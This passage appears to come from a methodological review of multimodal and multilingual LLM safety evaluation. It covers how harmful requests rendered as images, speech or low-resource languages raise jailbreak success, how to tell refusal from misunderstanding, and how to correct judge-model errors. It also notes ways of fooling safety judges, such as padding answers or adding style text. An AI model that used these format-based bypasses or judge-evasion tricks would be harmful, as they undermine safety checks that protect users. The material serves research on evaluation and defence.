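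The test also leaves other explanations open. It has no condition that pairs a typed request with a blank image, which would be the counterpart of the neutral-audio control. Lee and colleagues don't name the judge or say what typed text accompanied the images. They showed that models could transcribe rendered text almost perfectly, but they tested this with factual passages and smaller models from the same families. The harmful requests were probably just as legible, since the researchers used a plain template, but it would have been easy to check them directly.

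In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared typed and image versions on three models that reason before answering. They used 100 requests from FigStep, a test set designed to get past the refusals of image models. They added typed safety guidance stating that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse it. For LLaVA-CoT, they also reported attack success without the guidance.

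| Model | Safety guidance | Typed | In an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | No | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Yes | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | Yes | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | Yes | 2.0% | 21.0% |

All three models gave more harmful answers to images than to typed requests, but the guidance makes the gaps harder to interpret. LLaVA-CoT's gap grew from about 15 points without guidance to 52 with it, because the guidance stopped every harmful answer to typed requests but only about a quarter of those to images. The results with guidance therefore mainly show that a typed warning protects a model less well when the request is in an image. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other versions of the warning, and the best reduced attack success only to 25% for LLaVA-CoT and 23% for R1-OneVision.

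LLaVA-CoT's typed requests also came without an image, and the model doesn't use its multimodal reasoning mode when there is no image. That difference may explain some of its gap. Attaching a blank image to the typed requests might have kept the mode the same, which is a good reason to include this control.

Similar accuracy in two formats does not guarantee similar safety. MiMo-VL-7B-RL's accuracy on VISTA-Bench was only 0.3 points lower for images than for text, the smallest loss that Liu and colleagues highlight, but its rate of harmful answers was 19 points higher for images, at least with the guidance in place.

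### Rendering settings

As with recordings, the typed and image versions should come from the same file, and any item excluded from one has to be excluded from the other. The researcher also needs to look at the images, because a renderer may cut off a long line or print empty boxes if the font lacks a script's characters. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model compare each rendered question with its source and sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. Van Sprang and colleagues left out long questions and those with mathematical code, which are harder to transcribe.

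Resizing can alter an image after the researcher has approved it. Lee and colleagues measured how readily models accepted a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted such passages somewhat more often as images than as text. When the researchers split its images into small square views, as a LLaVA model does, the same model accepted the passages much more often as text. A paper should therefore report the image size that reaches the model as well as the size of the original file.

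An image version shouldn't highlight the harmful words unless the typed version also marks them. Lee and colleagues found that colouring a whole passage or its background made little difference, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

| Setting | Fix in the main test | Vary in a separate test | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font | One plain printed font | A second printed font; handwriting separately | Font name |
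| Size and resolution | Large enough for near-perfect transcription by every model | A lower resolution | Letter height in pixels; image size before and after resizing |
| Colour | Black on white, no highlighting | One other text colour | Text and background colours |
| Layout | Same line width and margins | A realistic page with the same words | A sample image of a harmless request |
| Instruction | Equivalent wording, typed in both formats | Instruction inside the image | Exact wording and position |
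| Presence of an image | A blank image with the typed request | The typed request alone | Rates with and without the blank image |
| Reasoning | Same mode and answer limit in both formats | An instruction to reason, added in both formats | Average answer length by format |

For the separate tests, the researcher can assign renderings at random within each harm category, as with voices. If every request instead appears in several fonts and colours, the paper should report the average over the renderings.

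## Telling misunderstanding from safe behaviour

A harmless answer may come from caution or from misunderstanding. Researchers can use four kinds of test to tell the two apart.

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling deflections separately | How often an answer neither refuses nor addresses the request | The label doesn't show why the model deflected |
| Benign twins | Whether the model can follow similar harmless requests in the same format | Says nothing about any particular harmful request |
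| Asking for a restatement | Whether the model can say what a request asks for | The model may leave out the harmful part and still pass |
| Reading the model's probabilities or activations | What the model can recover without writing an answer | Needs access to the model's internals, and the model may not use what it can recover |

### Labelling deflections

The easiest test is to give the judge a separate label for deflections. Nawal and colleagues used a second judge model to re-examine answers that a first judge had labelled non-harmful. In one part of their experiment, models received an English request and a web page in Chinese or Hindi, and had to answer in the language of the page. The researchers sampled 200 non-harmful answers from four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited the language as a problem or gave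 no usable answer, and the second judge labelled the remaining 8.5% at least partly harmful.

Refusals made up only 17.9% of the small models' non-harmful answers when the pages were in Igbo and Swahili. For the four closed-weight models, the share was between 77% and 91% in each of the four languages. A low harm rate is therefore much better evidence of safe behaviour for the closed-weight models than for the small ones.

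These labels are uncertain because no person checked them, which Nawal and colleagues list as a limitation. The 51.5% also includes generic answers that stay on topic but contain nothing usable, and a model may give such an answer to avoid helping. Without these generic answers, the figure is 34.5%. Answers such as "I can't read this page" also need an explicit rule, because a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count them as refusals.

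People also find deflections hard to label. In *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026), a test of spoken requests, two people sorted 180 answers into refusals, deflections and harmful answers. They disagreed on 24, and in 21 of those one person saw a deflection and the other a harmful answer. Neither labelled an answer harmful that the other had labelled a refusal. The 2025 version of *Omni-SafetyBench* compared four judge models with three human annotators. The judges matched the annotators at least 99% of the time on refusals, but only 87% to 93% on whether the tested model had understood the request.

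### Benign twins

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without its refusal rate on harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, the highest rate among the six low-resource languages tested. It also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests, so the high refusal rate on harmful ones doesn't show that the model was safer in Yoruba.

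A control of this kind needs a baseline rate that can both rise and fall. Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a request to summarise the same web page. The closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of these harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the share for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. The models clearly distinguished less between harmful and harmless requests in Igbo. However, the result is weaker evidence against a general tendency to fetch more pages in Igbo, because the rate for harmless requests was already too high in English to rise much.

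Ceccatelli and colleagues used twins to argue that misunderstanding didn't cause a safety gap. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 twins from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and translated them from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also made versions that mix two languages within a sentence. They used a synthesiser to record all the versions in one voice, then played them to nine models. The table shows the averages.

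| Speech | Harmful: refused | Harmful: deflected | Harmful: harmful answer | Twin: refused | Twin: deflected | Twin: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% | 24.6% | 4.6% | 70.9% |
| English and another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% | 24.8% | 7.4% | 67.6% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 55.7% |

Compliance with twins fell from 70.9% to 55.7% between the first and last rows, so the models evidently understood less. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that a model deflects a request it can't recover, so a loss of understanding alone should make harmful answers rarer. Harmful answers instead rose from 16.39% to 20.92%, and the researchers conclude that misunderstanding can't explain the rise.

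This reasoning holds when a model misses a request completely, but a model can also understand part of a request. If it catches the topic but misses the words that make the request harmful, it may help where it would otherwise have refused. Some of the twins are close enough to their harmful counterparts for this to happen. One asks about businesses that misused charitable donations, while the harmful version asks for a plan to misuse them. The judge's instructions count any on-topic answer as harmful if it has some value towards the harmful goal, so an answer to the milder question could count. Partial misunderstanding could therefore raise the attack success rate.

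The averages also cover different sets of languages. The first row includes English, which typically drew the fewest harmful answers, and the last row doesn't. In the extreme case where no English request got a harmful answer, the other four languages in the first row would average 20.5%, and the rise would almost disappear.

Two individual models provide better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 76.6% of the twins in one language and 74.4% in mixed speech without English, so its understanding hardly changed, but its attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. For GPT-4o, compliance with twins fell from 87.3% to 79.0% while attack success rose from 6.8% to 16.8%. The missing English can't explain these increases, because even if neither model had given any harmful answers in English, the other four languages would average only 3.4% for Gemini and 8.5% for GPT-4o. Mixing languages probably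 did make both models less safe, although partial misunderstanding and errors by the judge may have contributed to the increases. The judge agreed with people on 87.8% of sampled answers in one language but only 76.7% in mixed speech without English.

SALMoNN's attack success rate, by contrast, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%, and its refusals rose from 72% to 84%. Its refusals of harmful requests are poor evidence that it recognised the harm, because in mixed speech without English it also refused 69% of the harmless twins and answered only 13%.

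Compliance with twins is an imperfect measure of understanding in this study, because the models refused a quarter of them even in a single language. The share of twins they deflected is more informative. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing twins that every tested model answers as typed text. If a model then fails to answer one in another format, misunderstanding is a more likely reason.

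General language tests are a poor substitute for twins. Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested the models on spoken mathematics, transcription and topic recognition, and cite the good scores of some unsafe models as evidence against misunderstanding. But they ran these tests only in single languages, so the scores don't show how well the models understood mixed speech. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Gemma 3n scored 94% on transcription but solved only 2% of the mathematics questions, mostly because it gave no answer.

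### Asking the model to restate the request

A researcher can check whether a model understood a particular harmful request by asking the model to restate it. In the two-pass test for images, the model transcribes the request. For a translated request, it can write a summary in English instead. Nawal and colleagues told ten models to summarise each translated request in one English sentence and say whether it was harmful, without fulfilling or refusing it. GPT-4o then compared each summary with the original. The table shows how often they matched.

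| Models | English | Chinese | Hindi | Haitian Creole | Swahili | Lao | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 99.2% | 93.6% | 82.3% | 48.4% | 44.0% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 99.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 92.9% | 60.1% |
| Closed-weight | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 94.7% | 73.5% |

Poor translation explains little of the low score in Igbo. The small models still recovered only 14.2% of the requests that passed the strictest translation checks.

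This test is lenient because GPT-4o was told to accept a summary even if the model had softened the request or made it sound safe. A model that missed the harmful part could therefore pass, so the test can't rule out the partial misunderstanding that weakens the SpeechJBB argument. A stricter rule would require the summary to include the harmful purpose. The scores also exclude responses with no readable summary, which made up 4% to 10% of the small models' responses in each language. Counting those as failures would lower the scores slightly.

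The model should restate the request in a separate conversation, because restating it can change the model's answer. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested harmful requests in an unfamiliar written form. When models first rewrote a request in its usual form and then answered their own version, refusal rates rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and written form. In one of them, Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%.

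Nawal and colleagues linked the summaries to the same models' answers in the main experiment, where the models had also fetched an English web page. The next table shows how often those answers were harmful in English and in the four lower-resource languages (Haitian Creole, Swahili, Lao and Igbo). Both rates in each pair cover the same requests, excluding copyright requests.

| Models | Understood: English | Understood: translated | Not understood: English | Not understood: translated |
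|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 67.9% | 71.0% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion parameters | 48.2% | 52.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Closed-weight | 47.8% | 67.1% | 42.7% | 70.7% |

In translation, the small models gave fewer harmful answers only to requests they hadn't understood, so their apparent gain in safety probably came from misunderstanding. This result depends on which requests are included. When copyright requests were added, the small models' harm rate also fell for requests they had understood, from 79.8% to 69.4%.

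The closed-weight models gave harmful answers to 71% of translated requests that they supposedly hadn't understood. The web page, which directly supported the harmful act, may have revealed what the user wanted. The models may also have understood some requests but restated them badly. Either way, a failed restatement doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the request when it answered.

### Tests that don't use the model's answer

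Many studies use a model's answer to judge whether it understood the request, and count every refusal as understanding. This is circular if the researcher then uses those judgements to measure how often the model refuses requests it understands. Suppose a model understands 50 of 100 requests and refuses 25 of them. It also refuses 25 of the other 50 because of a single alarming word. Its true refusal rate among understood requests is 50%, but a researcher who counts all the refusals as understood will calculate 50 out of 75, or 67%.

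Bin Safi avoided the problem with a multiple-choice test. The test gave each model a request in the unfamiliar written form, followed by four possible meanings with similar wording and length. Bin Safi then measured the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters, without having it write a response, so it couldn't refuse.

Small models often pick the same answer letter regardless of the options' content. Bin Safi therefore asked every question four times, with the correct meaning in a different position each time, so a model that always picked the same letter would score 25%. Bin Safi also ran an easier version in which one option was an exact copy of the request, and excluded the six of 18 combinations of model and written form that failed it.

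In the remaining 12 combinations, the models identified a request's meaning more often than they refused or addressed the request when answering freely, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. For one set of Arabic requests, Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning 78.5% of the time but refused only 5%. It refused 94% of the same requests when they were in standard Arabic script.

Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals. Averaged over ten models, off-topic answers to the Arabic requests rose from 1.2% to 64.2%. No model gave specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of its answers to the unfamiliar forms. Reporting only refusal rates would have made it look as if the models had become far less safe.

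The multiple-choice test probably overstates understanding, because the options give the model clues it doesn't have when it answers the request itself. Qwen3-4B's score on the Arabic requests fell from 78.5% to 56.5% when the four options were in English. The test also used only 50 requests per combination, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many closed products don't provide.

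A more basic limit is that a model may be able to identify a request's meaning when asked but not do so while answering it. Models refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they could identify, though this was more than the 8.1% they refused of the others. A good score therefore shows that the model could have understood a request, but a researcher still has to read the answer to see whether it did.

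### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers can also look for signs of harm recognition in a model's internal activations. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

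The researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave them a direction in the model's activations, and they scored the harmfulness of each new request by how far its activations lay along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in several cases where the model refused few harmful requests.

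The direction also affects whether models refuse. Removing it from the activations cut the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in the other two models. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction on average, which may be why models refused them less often. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones.

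These results rule out the simplest form of misunderstanding, in which the models detect nothing harmful in low-resource languages. But they don't show that a model understood each request, because a few alarming words might raise the score even if the model missed what the user wanted. The method also requires access to activations, and larger models may behave differently.

### Rates among understood requests

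Once a researcher knows which requests a model understood, it is tempting to calculate safety rates on those alone. Omni-SafetyBench does this for 972 harmful requests, each in 24 versions. Four versions use a single format, eight pair text with an image, video or recording, and twelve combine text and sound with an image or video. For each version,

conditional attack success rate = understood requests with a harmful answer / understood requests.

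The conditional refusal rate divides the number of refused requests by the same denominator. To decide whether a model understood a request, the researchers ask it a separate, harmless question about what it perceives. Five judge models vote on understanding, harm and refusal, and people review three-to-two splits. The 2025 version of the benchmark instead inferred understanding from the answer and counted refusals as understood, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the new ones.

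The benchmark combines the two rates into a safety score:

safety score = (1 − conditional attack success rate) × (1 + 0.5 × conditional refusal rate) / 1.5.

It then measures how much this score varies between versions, using a consistency score of e^(−5*σ*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a consistency score of 0.78, and one of 0.20 gives 0.37.

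A model can be consistent and still unsafe. Unified-IO2-xxlarge has the highest consistency score of the 11 models tested (0.83) and the lowest average safety score (0.30). A model can also score high on consistency without treating the same request alike across formats. If it refused 80% of requests in every format, it would get a perfect score even if it refused a different 80% in each one.

Some of the published safety scores don't match the formula. When text is paired with one other format, Gemini-3-Pro has a conditional attack success rate of 19.76% and a conditional refusal rate of 57.42%. The formula then gives a safety score of about 0.69, but the published score is 0.78. Averaging over the eight versions can't explain a difference that large, so at least one of the three published figures must be wrong.

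Comparing formats only on the requests the model understood in each one can mislead, even when the figures are correct. Suppose a model understands all 100 requests in a test as text and refuses 90 of them. As speech, it understands 70, refuses 60 of those and deflects the 30 it doesn't understand.

| Requests | Number | Refused as text | Refused as speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood as speech | 70 | 68 (97%) | 60 (86%) |
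| Not understood as speech | 30 | 22 (73%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |

Of the 70 requests that the model understood as speech, it refused 86% as speech and 97% (68 of 70) as text, a drop of 11 points. The conditional refusal rates, 90% for text and 86% for speech, show a drop of only 4 points because the requests that the model misunderstood as speech were also the ones it refused least often as text.

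In text form, the model refused 90% of all requests and 97% of those it understood as speech, so this error is 7 points. If the model had instead misunderstood the spoken versions of the requests it refused most often as text, the unmatched comparison would have exaggerated the drop.

Nawal and colleagues' results show that the error can be large. For the two mid-sized open models, the harm rate in English was 48.2% on requests the models understood in the lower-resource languages and 13.3% on those they didn't. Comparing the English rate for all requests with the translated rate for understood ones would therefore exaggerate the increase in harm, which was only 4.5 points on matched requests.

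A study should first report, for each format, the shares of all requests that the model refused, deflected, answered harmlessly and answered harmfully. These figures don't depend on the comprehension check. In the example, the refusal rate over all requests falls by 30 percentage points, mostly because of requests the model didn't understand.

The study should then compare the formats on the requests that the model understood in both. Zhou and colleagues' comprehension subset also allows this comparison. The study should list the excluded requests by type of harm and state how the model responded to them as text. The set of understood requests can differ between models, so a ranking of several models should use only requests that all of them understood in both formats.

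Errors in the comprehension check carry over into the matched comparison. Running the check on the typed originals too helps to find them, because if a model fails to restate a plainly worded English request, the problem is probably the check and not the format. Repeating the analysis with two scoring rules also helps. The lenient rule accepts a restatement that gets the topic right, while the strict rule also requires it to include the harmful purpose. If the gap between formats appears only under the lenient rule, partial misunderstanding is a likely cause.

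## Checking whether the judge model is equally accurate in every format

An attack success rate counts the answers that a judge model labels harmful, which may differ from the number that are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the judge as a stand-in, often a poor one, for the criterion a researcher cares about. Even a judge that is accurate on average can create, hide or reverse a gap between formats if it makes errors more often in one format than in another.

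### How judge errors create a gap

The earlier formula for judge errors gives the expected measured rate, *m*, from the true share of harmful answers, *p*, and the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

*m* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*).

Say that 5% of answers are truly harmful in both text and speech, and that the judge catches 90% of them in both. If its FPR is 2% for answers to typed requests and 8% for answers to spoken ones, the measured rates are

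- typed: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.4%
- spoken: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 12.1%

Speech looks almost twice as dangerous as text, although the model gave harmful answers equally often in both formats. False positives matter most when harm is rare, and here there are 19 harmless answers for every harmful one. If the judge's true positive rate for speech fell from 90% to 60%, the measured rate of harmful answers would fall by only 1.5 points.

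When both error rates are the same in the two formats, the formula gives

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = (TPR − FPR) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

If the judge's true positive and false positive rates are the same in every format, its errors make a real gap between formats look smaller but can't produce a gap where none exists. For example, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.8 points.

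### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the first formula for *p* recovers the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For text this is (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2), and for speech it is (12.1 − 8) / (90 − 8). Both equal 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends heavily on the error rates, which are often estimated from a small number of human labels. Suppose people label 50 answers to spoken requests as harmless, and the judge labels four of those as harmful. The estimated FPR is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. The corrected harm rate would be about 11% if the FPR were 2%, but minus 10%, which is impossible, if it were 19%.

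An approximate formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. If the judge labels *n* answers, and people have identified *n*₀ harmless and *n*₁ harmful ones to test it on, the variance of the corrected rate is about

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀ + *p*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

With 1,000 judged answers and 50 test answers of each kind, the 95% margin of error in the speech example is about nine points. Raising *n*₀ to 500 reduces it to below four points. Adding harmful test answers would hardly help, because *p*² is only 0.0025. The uncertainty also grows quickly as the judge gets weaker and its TPR and FPR get closer together.

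A researcher who has the answers can do better by sampling separately from those the judge flagged and those it didn't:

true harm rate = *m* × (harmful share of flagged answers) + (1 − *m*) × (harmful share of unflagged answers).

Suppose the judge flagged 121 of 1,000 answers to spoken requests. People check 100 of these and find 37 harmful, then check 300 of the other 879 and find two harmful. The estimated share of harmful answers is 5.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.6 points. This takes 400 labels, fewer than the 550 in the previous example, and the labels come from the answers the study is about. The same labels can be used to estimate the judge's TPR (88%) and FPR (8%). The first correction is still useful to readers who have only a paper's published rates.

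### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

Papers often report a judge's accuracy, the share of answers it labels correctly. Two formats can have the same accuracy but very different errors. In this example, the model gives 1,000 answers in each format:

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers the judge missed | 60 | 10 |
| Harmless answers the judge flagged | 20 | 70 |
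| Total flagged | 160 | 260 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The judge makes 80 errors in each format, yet its labels give a harm rate of 16% for text and 26% for speech. Missed harm lowers the rate and false alarms raise it, but each error reduces accuracy by the same amount.

Agreement statistics have the same weakness. Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language score 400 answers on the five-point harm scale that GPT-4o used as a judge. GPT-4o's score matched the speaker's exactly for 85% of the English answers, 81% of the Chinese and 78% of the Hindi. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was slightly higher in Chinese and Hindi (0.75 and 0.73) than in English (0.72). The two measures rank the languages differently, and neither shows whether GPT-4o overcounts harm.

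### The language of the answer

The input format affects the judge's accuracy mainly by changing the answer the judge reads. A translated request often gets an answer in the same language, although this depends on the model. When Nawal and colleagues translated requests into Igbo and Swahili, the small open models gave 71% of their answers in English, compared with 22% for the closed-weight models. A judge that is less accurate in Igbo would therefore distort the closed-weight models' results more.

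*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judge models label the same answer consistently across languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 356 questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers to them into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judge models then labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Of the questions, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and other openly harmful subjects.

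The table shows how often each judge's labels matched across the six languages. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Advice and decisions: match | Alpha | Openly harmful subjects: match | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.46 | 95% | 0.80 |
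| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | – | 85% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Command-A | 99% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0.51 | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.75 |

Command-A's labels for advice and decisions matched 99% of the time, but its alpha was almost zero. It gave nearly all of these answers the same label, so the match rate is weak evidence that it can recognise the few exceptions in every language. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, gave them all the same label, so its alpha is undefined.

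The judges were more consistent about refusals, with alpha ranging from 0.86 to 0.99 on openly harmful subjects. For such requests, refusal rates are probably easier to compare across languages than harm rates.

The study measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Some of the inconsistency may come from the translations, or from chance because the judges ran at their default temperatures.

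In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured judges' accuracy on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a multiple-choice question. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most judges favoured the English answer.

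Zhou, Luo and colleagues conclude that the answer's language usually affects a judge more than the question's language. The printed formulas for the two effects are swapped in their same-language test, which makes that result uncertain, but the test with mixed pairs supports the same conclusion. This suggests that showing the judge an English copy of a translated request won't remove most of the problem. However, the questions tested knowledge, and a judge may find harm easier or harder to recognise than a wrong answer.

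### Style and length

Models may answer more briefly, or in a different tone, when a request arrives as speech or an image. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how style affects four open judges. They took 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report or a story. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and matched at least 99% of them, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

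Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy, and the news style had mixed effects. Stories caused the largest errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the error rates and should be 50% in every row.

| Judge | Harmful missed: original | Harmful missed: story | Harmless flagged: original | Harmless flagged: story | All flagged: original | All flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
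| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 54% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 55% | 47% |

WildGuard's accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, but the harm rate it measured fell by eight points because it missed more harmful answers and raised fewer false alarms. The samples are small, and the extra misses amount to five answers.

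Length can matter even more. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless material to the answers, the HarmBench judge missed 94% of the harmful ones at the greatest length, up from 12%. They were deliberately trying to mislead the judge, so ordinary differences in length should have much smaller effects.

Rewriting an answer always risks changing its content a little. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by leaving 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals untouched and adding a short fixed text before or after each one. It tested nine such additions on eight judges. Judges can also label identical input differently from one run to the next, so most of them scored the unchanged answers three times. The paper attributed label changes to style only when they were more frequent than this random variation.

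The additions affected judges differently, so results for one judge are a poor guide to another. Most judges' labels barely changed, but two judges had clear weaknesses. One addition switched 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" labels to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another switched 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct labels, but only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. No addition changed the labels of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open safety classifier from OpenAI, by more than its random variation of 1.5%.

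Even with a majority vote over three runs, the GPT-4o-mini judge still switched 18.2% of its correct labels. A stricter prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content cut the figure to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told the judge to grade content and not tone, so an instruction that sounds adequate still needs testing.

These additions were artificial, but if a model phrases its harmful answers more cautiously in speech than in text, a judge with this weakness would miss more of them in speech. Zhou, Ye and colleagues also found that the effect of the same addition depended on which model wrote the answer. GPT-4o-mini switched 39% of its correct labels for answers from Vicuna-13B, but only 8% for those from GPT-4.

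*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines judges in a harder setting, where researchers use jailbreak methods to get harmful answers. People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were right little more than half the time. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

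The coin-flip comparison applies only to difficult cases, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged. This excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, a precision of 22% for the judge that flagged them. The study can't show how much harm that judge missed.

The researchers correct attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the speech example above, this would reduce the rate from 12.1% to 4.5%, but the corrected rate would still leave out harmful answers that the judge didn't flag. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so precision measured in one format shouldn't be used to correct the rate in another.

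False positives matter more when a request counts as a success if any one of many attempts is flagged as harmful. If a judge has a 2% false positive rate and a model gives 50 harmless answers to a request, the judge has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that samples many answers had the highest reported attack success rate but the lowest after correction. If formats get different numbers of attempts, their measured success rates can therefore differ even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

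### Judges that receive the image or the recording

Some judges receive only the request and the answer as text, while others also receive the original image or recording. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on about 400 Japanese answers to questions about images. The harm in these questions came from the combination of image and text. The paper also tests whether giving the judge a human-written reference answer helps.

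The table shows precision and recall (also called the TPR). Recall divided by precision is the number of answers the judge flagged for each answer people considered unsafe, so a value of 1 means the judge flagged as many answers as people did.

| Judge | Image | Model answer | Recall | Precision | Flagged per truly unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 32% | 58% | 0.55 |
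| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 48% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 28% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 51% | 44% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 34% | 45% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 70% | 30% | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 24% | 37% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 60% | 32% | 1.88 |

Without a model answer to compare against, both judges missed at least two thirds of the unsafe answers. Giving the judges the image usually helped a little. Giving them the model answer had a larger effect, but it caused GPT-4o to mark down short, safe replies because they differed from the fuller model answer.

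Overall performance hides the bias here too. With the image, adding the model answer roughly tripled the number of answers GPT-4o flagged, but its macro F1, a combined score for recognising safe and unsafe answers, only moved from 0.67 to 0.66. A comparison that gave the judge a model answer for only one format could produce a large gap in either direction.

When the whole request exists as text, the researcher can give the judge the same typed source text in every format, so that only differences in the answers can affect its labels. This also makes deflections easier to spot, because the judge can compare the answer with what the user asked. If part of the request exists only as a picture, the judge needs the picture or a careful description of it.

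Hearing the recording of a spoken dialogue doesn't reliably help a judge detect unsafe content. Ivry and Watanabe gave six judges that accept audio the exact transcript, the recording or both. They measured how far each judge's safety score, from 0 to 1, fell when one turn in a harmless dialogue was made unsafe, and reported the fall at the severity level where it was smallest. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell by 0.03 with the transcript and 0.09 with the recording, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell by 0.04 with the transcript, but with the recording it rated the unsafe dialogues 0.06 safer than the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 0.08 with either the transcript or the recording.

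If the tested model answers in speech, a speech recogniser has to transcribe the answer before a text judge can label it. Ivry and Watanabe's transcripts showed that a few misheard words can make the judge miss harm, which lowers its TPR for speech. The model's own text output is a better choice where it exists. Otherwise, the researcher can put a sample of typed answers through a speech synthesiser and the same recogniser, then judge them again. If the labels change, transcription may explain part of the gap.

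### Translating answers into English before judging

Judges often work best in English, so one remedy is to translate every answer into English before judging it. Nawal and colleagues tried this in two ways, keeping GPT-4o as the judge.

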